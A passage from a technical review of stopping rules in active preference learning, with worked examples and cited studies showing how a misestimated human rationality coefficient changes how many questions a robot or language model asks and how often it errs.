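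chance of stopping on the wrong reward = 1 / (1 + exp(β\* × k))

The right reward gains 0.46 per answer on average when β\* = 1. Dividing the average final lead by this figure gives the average number of answers:

average number of answers = k × (1 - 2 × chance of being wrong) / 0.46

| β̂ | Lead needed | Average number of answers | How often the learner is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 26.9% |
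| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 32 | about 3 times in 10 million |

Raising the threshold does little to delay the learner with β̂ = 5. At 99%, it still stops after one answer. The designers would have to set the threshold at about 99.996% to make it wait for a lead of 3.

Under this rule, a low β̂ makes the learner ask more questions but make fewer mistakes. A modest underestimate adds a modest number of questions. With β̂ = 0.5, the learner needs a lead of 6, which takes about 13 answers, and it is wrong 0.25% of the time.

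Checking the belief after every answer does not by itself make the result unreliable. The learner with β̂ = 1 stops at a belief of 95.3% and is right 95.3% of the time. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) proves a more general result for a method that stops when the chosen option has a low enough probability of falling short of the best one by more than a set margin. The bound on this probability holds even though earlier answers determine both the later questions and the stopping time. According to the paper, the actual error rate depends on how well the priors for the person's preferences and noise match reality.

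### Stopping when a question costs more than it tells

Under another rule, the learner stops asking when the expected information gain from the next question falls below a threshold, say 0.05 bits. With β̂ = 5, the expected gain is 0.94 bits for the first question and only 0.044 for the second, so the learner asks once. With β̂ = 1, the expected gain is 0.16 bits at the start, 0.13 at a lead of 1, 0.07 at a lead of 2 and 0.03 at a lead of 3, where the learner stops. With β̂ = 0.2, the expected gain is only 0.007 bits even for the first question, so the learner never asks and has to guess.

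As the previous section showed, an answer would improve this last learner's log score by 0.059 on average, more than the penalty for asking. With this penalty, any learner with β̂ below about 0.54 never asks, so underestimating the person's rationality coefficient by a factor of two is enough to prevent all learning.

A lower cost can reverse the effect:

| β̂ | Average answers at 0.05 bits | Wrong at 0.05 bits | Average answers at 0.005 bits | Wrong at 0.005 bits |
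|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 26.9% | 3.3 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 4.7% | 10.7 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 15.1 | 0.09% |

A low β̂ makes each answer look less informative, which favors stopping, but it also keeps the learner uncertain for longer, which favors continuing. The reason to stop is stronger at a threshold of 0.05 bits, and the reason to continue is stronger at 0.005 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for robots that learn from comparisons. The robot looks for the question with the highest expected information gain minus a penalty for asking it, and stops asking if that difference is negative. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret.

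They state as a theorem that stopping is optimal exactly when no single question is worth its cost. The proof relies on the fact that a list of questions never provides more information than the sum of what each would provide alone, so if no single question is worth its cost, no list is either.

The argument covers lists fixed in advance, but a learner can decide after each answer whether to go on. In the two-reward example, with the correct β̂ = 1 and a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, a learner following the rule stops at a lead of 3. The next answer has a 29% chance of reducing the lead to 2, where another question would be worth asking. So the learner does better to wait for a lead of 4, which gives an average gain minus penalties of 0.453 bits, compared with 0.431 under the rule. A learner following the rule therefore stops too early even when β̂ is right, although the loss is small.

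The simulations by Bıyık and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested the stopping rule on a simple mathematical system, a driving task, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm. They assigned a lower cost to questions in which the two options differed mainly in one feature, because such questions may be easier to interpret. They set the overall cost level by simulating 100 people and finding the cost at which the robot would stop once its estimate had levelled off. They then tested the rule on 100 other simulated people. In all four tasks, the rule ended the questioning when the total information gain minus cost was close to its maximum. A constant cost per question gave similar results.

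β̂ was correct in these simulations too, and the score would not have revealed the damage from a wrong value, because it adds up the learner's own estimates of information gain. Tuning the cost on real people with known rewards could partly correct for a wrong β̂, since a learner that expects too little from each question would end up with a lower cost.

*VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to a user's values, avoids setting a fixed threshold in bits. It asks survey questions until the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of the best question's value at the start. In the two-reward example, this kind of rule with a fraction of 25% stops at a lead of 1 with β̂ = 5, 3 with β̂ = 1 and 14 with β̂ = 0.2. The low β̂ again leads to about 30 questions instead of none, because it reduces the best question's value at the start as well as later. *VISTA* itself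 estimates answer probabilities from earlier respondents, so its noise level comes from data.

### Stopping when an answer would not improve the decision

Uncertainty can be measured in bits, but the person cares about what the system does next. In *CATWAY* (2026), a robot that can ask about an instruction before acting should do so if it expects the answer to reduce the loss from its decision by more than the penalty for asking. The paper proves that this rule is optimal for a single round of questions if the robot's posterior is the true one.

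The risky action from an earlier section, which gains 1 or loses 10, shows why that condition matters. After one answer of A, a learner with β̂ = 5 plans to take the action. It assigns only a 1.3% chance to the next answer being B, which would stop it from making a bad bet, so it calculates the question's value as 0.06. With β\* = 1, the chance of a B is 39%, and the question's actual value is 1.77, about 30 times as much.

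This rule can make the learner stop too early even when β̂ is correct. With β̂ = 1, the learner takes the risky action only at a lead of 3. After one answer, no single further answer can change its decision, so it treats another question as worthless and stops. But a learner that continues to a lead of 3 earns 0.48 on average from about six answers in total, which is worthwhile if each question reduces the reward by less than about 0.08. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the same general point about language models, that a question with little immediate value may still be useful because its answer makes later questions useful.

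*When to Ask a Question* (2026) instead calculates how many features of a task a language model should ask the user about in total, weighing the burden of answering against how closely the output matches the user's preferences. The calculation assumes that the model knows how preferences are distributed across users and that each answer reveals the preference it concerns. The second assumption corresponds to an infinite β̂, so the result cannot show how many extra questions the model should ask a user whose answers are unreliable.

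### Stopping when regret is probably low

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot stop requesting demonstrations when it is confident that its policy has low regret. They use the same normalised regret as Ghosal and colleagues, on which 0 is the best policy and 1 is a random one. After each demonstration, the robot:

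- draws many possible rewards from its posterior
- finds the best policy for the most probable reward
- calculates the regret of that policy under each of the sampled rewards
- takes a high level of regret that few of the samples exceed, such as the 95th percentile
- stops if that level is below a chosen limit

The percentile is a form of value at risk. The robot can only estimate it from a limited number of samples, so it uses a slightly higher regret from the sample. With 1,000 samples, it would use the 961st lowest regret instead of the 950th. This allows for sampling error but not for a wrong β̂, which distorts the posterior from which the robot draws all the samples.

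In the two-reward example, the learner's choice has a regret of 0 if the favoured reward is right and 2 if it is wrong, since a random choice would be right half the time. Apart from sampling error, the 95th percentile of regret falls to 0 once the learner is at least 95% sure. This rule then gives the same numbers as the first, including the 26.9% error rate with β̂ = 5.

The rules differ when the remaining rewards recommend the same action. If one reward makes A better by 1 and the other makes it better by 2, the learner may be very unsure which is right, but choosing A has no regret under either. A regret limit therefore lets it stop asking immediately, whatever the value of β̂. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which evaluates how language models reason about preferences, draws a similar distinction. A confident model may choose an action that fails under a possibility the information leaves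 open, while an unsure one may already have enough information to act.

Trinh and colleagues tested their rule on gridworlds, a driving task, a lunar landing game and a task in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding lava. They compared it with two simpler rules:

- The convergence rule stops when the policy has stayed the same over several demonstrations.
- The validation rule holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy matches all of them.

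The main measure was the F1 score, which falls when the robot stops too soon or continues when it could stop. In gridworlds and driving, the regret rule scored close to the maximum of 1 at every limit from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed somewhat fewer demonstrations than the regret rule in these two tasks, but its F1 score was much lower. In the other two tasks, the regret rule needed the fewest demonstrations. Across all the tasks, its advantage in F1 score was statistically significant against the convergence rule but not against the validation rule.

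The regret rule also required far fewer demonstrations than a guarantee from an earlier theory, which would have required about 1.6 million to reach a limit of 0.1 in gridworlds. Letting the robot choose where the next demonstration started reduced the number needed by about another 13% in the gridworld and driving tasks.

The paper defines β as confidence in the demonstrator but reports no value for it. In the main simulations, the demonstrators always acted optimally, so any finite β̂ was an underestimate. These results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when β̂ is too high, which is the more dangerous error under this rule.

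A smaller experiment added suboptimal demonstrations. The rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and its overall accuracy stayed above 95% until the share exceeded about 30%. However, the robot apparently did not respond to worse demonstrations by asking for more, since the number it requested showed no clear trend as quality fell.

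Eleven people then taught the robot in gridworlds and driving, without knowing which rule it was using:

| Rule | States demonstrated, gridworld | States demonstrated, driving | Rating out of 5, gridworld | Rating out of 5, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret limit | 22% | 25% | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Convergence | 45% | 69% | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| Validation | 64% | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but those in the ratings were not. On average, 14% of people's demonstrations in gridworlds and 8% in driving were suboptimal, both below the level at which errors increased in the simulations. People also taught more efficiently than the simulated demonstrators, perhaps because they chose more informative examples. The study did not vary β̂, and Trinh and colleagues leave fitting it to individual demonstrators for future work.

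### Stopping without an assumed coefficient

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how to collect people's comparisons of language models' answers. Their method collects comparisons until it has identified, at a set confidence level, which answer people prefer in every pair. For each pair, it calculates a confidence interval for the log odds that people choose the first answer. The preferred answer is settled once this interval excludes zero.

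The log odds equal β\* times the reward gap. The method estimates their size and sign from the data, so it needs no β̂. A noisier person has log odds closer to zero, so the method collects more labels before it reaches a decision. The Boltzmann formula still has to be right, and no pair can be an exact tie, since the method would never reach a decision on it.

To get this guarantee, the method must first collect labels in a warm-up whose length depends on how one-sided people's choices can be. The warm-up is about 30 times as long when the most one-sided pair has log odds of 5 as when it has log odds of 1. Even with log odds of 1, the formula requires more than three million labels for 100 pairs described by ten features, at a 5% error rate. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler method that repeatedly asks about the pair whose interval would need to shrink most to exclude zero. It stops when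 a fixed labelling budget runs out, and so avoids the warm-up.

At the end of their full method, Zhao and Jun ask every question from the main phase again and fit the final reward to only the new answers. They do this because their confidence interval requires that the choice of questions not depend on the answers used to calculate it. The new answers could also be used to check the person's reliability, though that is not why Zhao and Jun collect them.

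### Checks before stopping

A learner could ask for one more answer before it stops, and keep asking if that answer contradicts the earlier ones. In the two-reward example with β̂ = 5 and a 95% threshold, this raises the required lead from 1 to 2. The learner then asks 3.3 questions on average, and its error rate falls from 26.9% to 11.9%, which is still well above the 5% implied by the threshold.

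Repeated questions are more useful for testing β̂. If the learner asks each of five questions twice, all with a gap of 1, a person with β\* = 1 contradicts themselves at least once 92% of the time, compared with 6.5% for a person with β\* = 5. Designers could therefore treat one contradiction as a sign that β̂ = 5 is too high. An underestimate takes far more repetitions to detect.

The validation rule in Trinh and colleagues' experiments is a related check that compares predicted behaviour with new demonstrations. It requires a perfect match, which is too strict for real people. If 14% of demonstrations are suboptimal, even a perfect policy would match all five held-back demonstrations only 47% of the time. Designers could instead compare the share of mismatches with the share expected under β̂, which would help to identify an overconfident learner without asking a noisy person for feedback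 indefinitely.

Another safeguard is to stop only if the decision to stop holds for every plausible β̂. Its effect depends on the stopping rule. Suppose the designers consider values from 0.2 to 5 plausible. Under the 95% rule, the lowest value always needs the largest lead, so the learner waits for a lead of 15, as it would with β̂ = 0.2. Under the information rule with a threshold of 0.05 bits, the learner continues as long as any value in the range makes another question worthwhile. This prevents it from stopping before it asks any questions, and it stops at a lead of 3, as it would with the correct β̂.

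Averaging over the possible values of β is less cautious than requiring them to agree. A learner that gives 0.2, 1 and 5 equal initial weight and stops asking at 95% confidence needs four As in a row, or a lead of six As over Bs if it has seen one B. For a person with β\* = 1, it is wrong about 0.6% of the time and asks about 15 questions on average. This is less than half as many questions as with β̂ = 0.2, but more than twice as many as with the correct value.

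Researchers have tested methods that use some of these ideas. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* treats the noise as unknown when deciding whether to stop, and examines both priors that match the true noise and priors that don't. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) chooses questions to limit worst-case regret while allowing for some inconsistent answers. Its method achieved lower worst-case regret than earlier methods in simulations with 50 people's preferences, and the paper also considers cases where the noise level used to select questions differs from the true one. Neither Bıyık and colleagues nor Trinh and colleagues combined their stopping rules with repeated questions or a range of coefficients.
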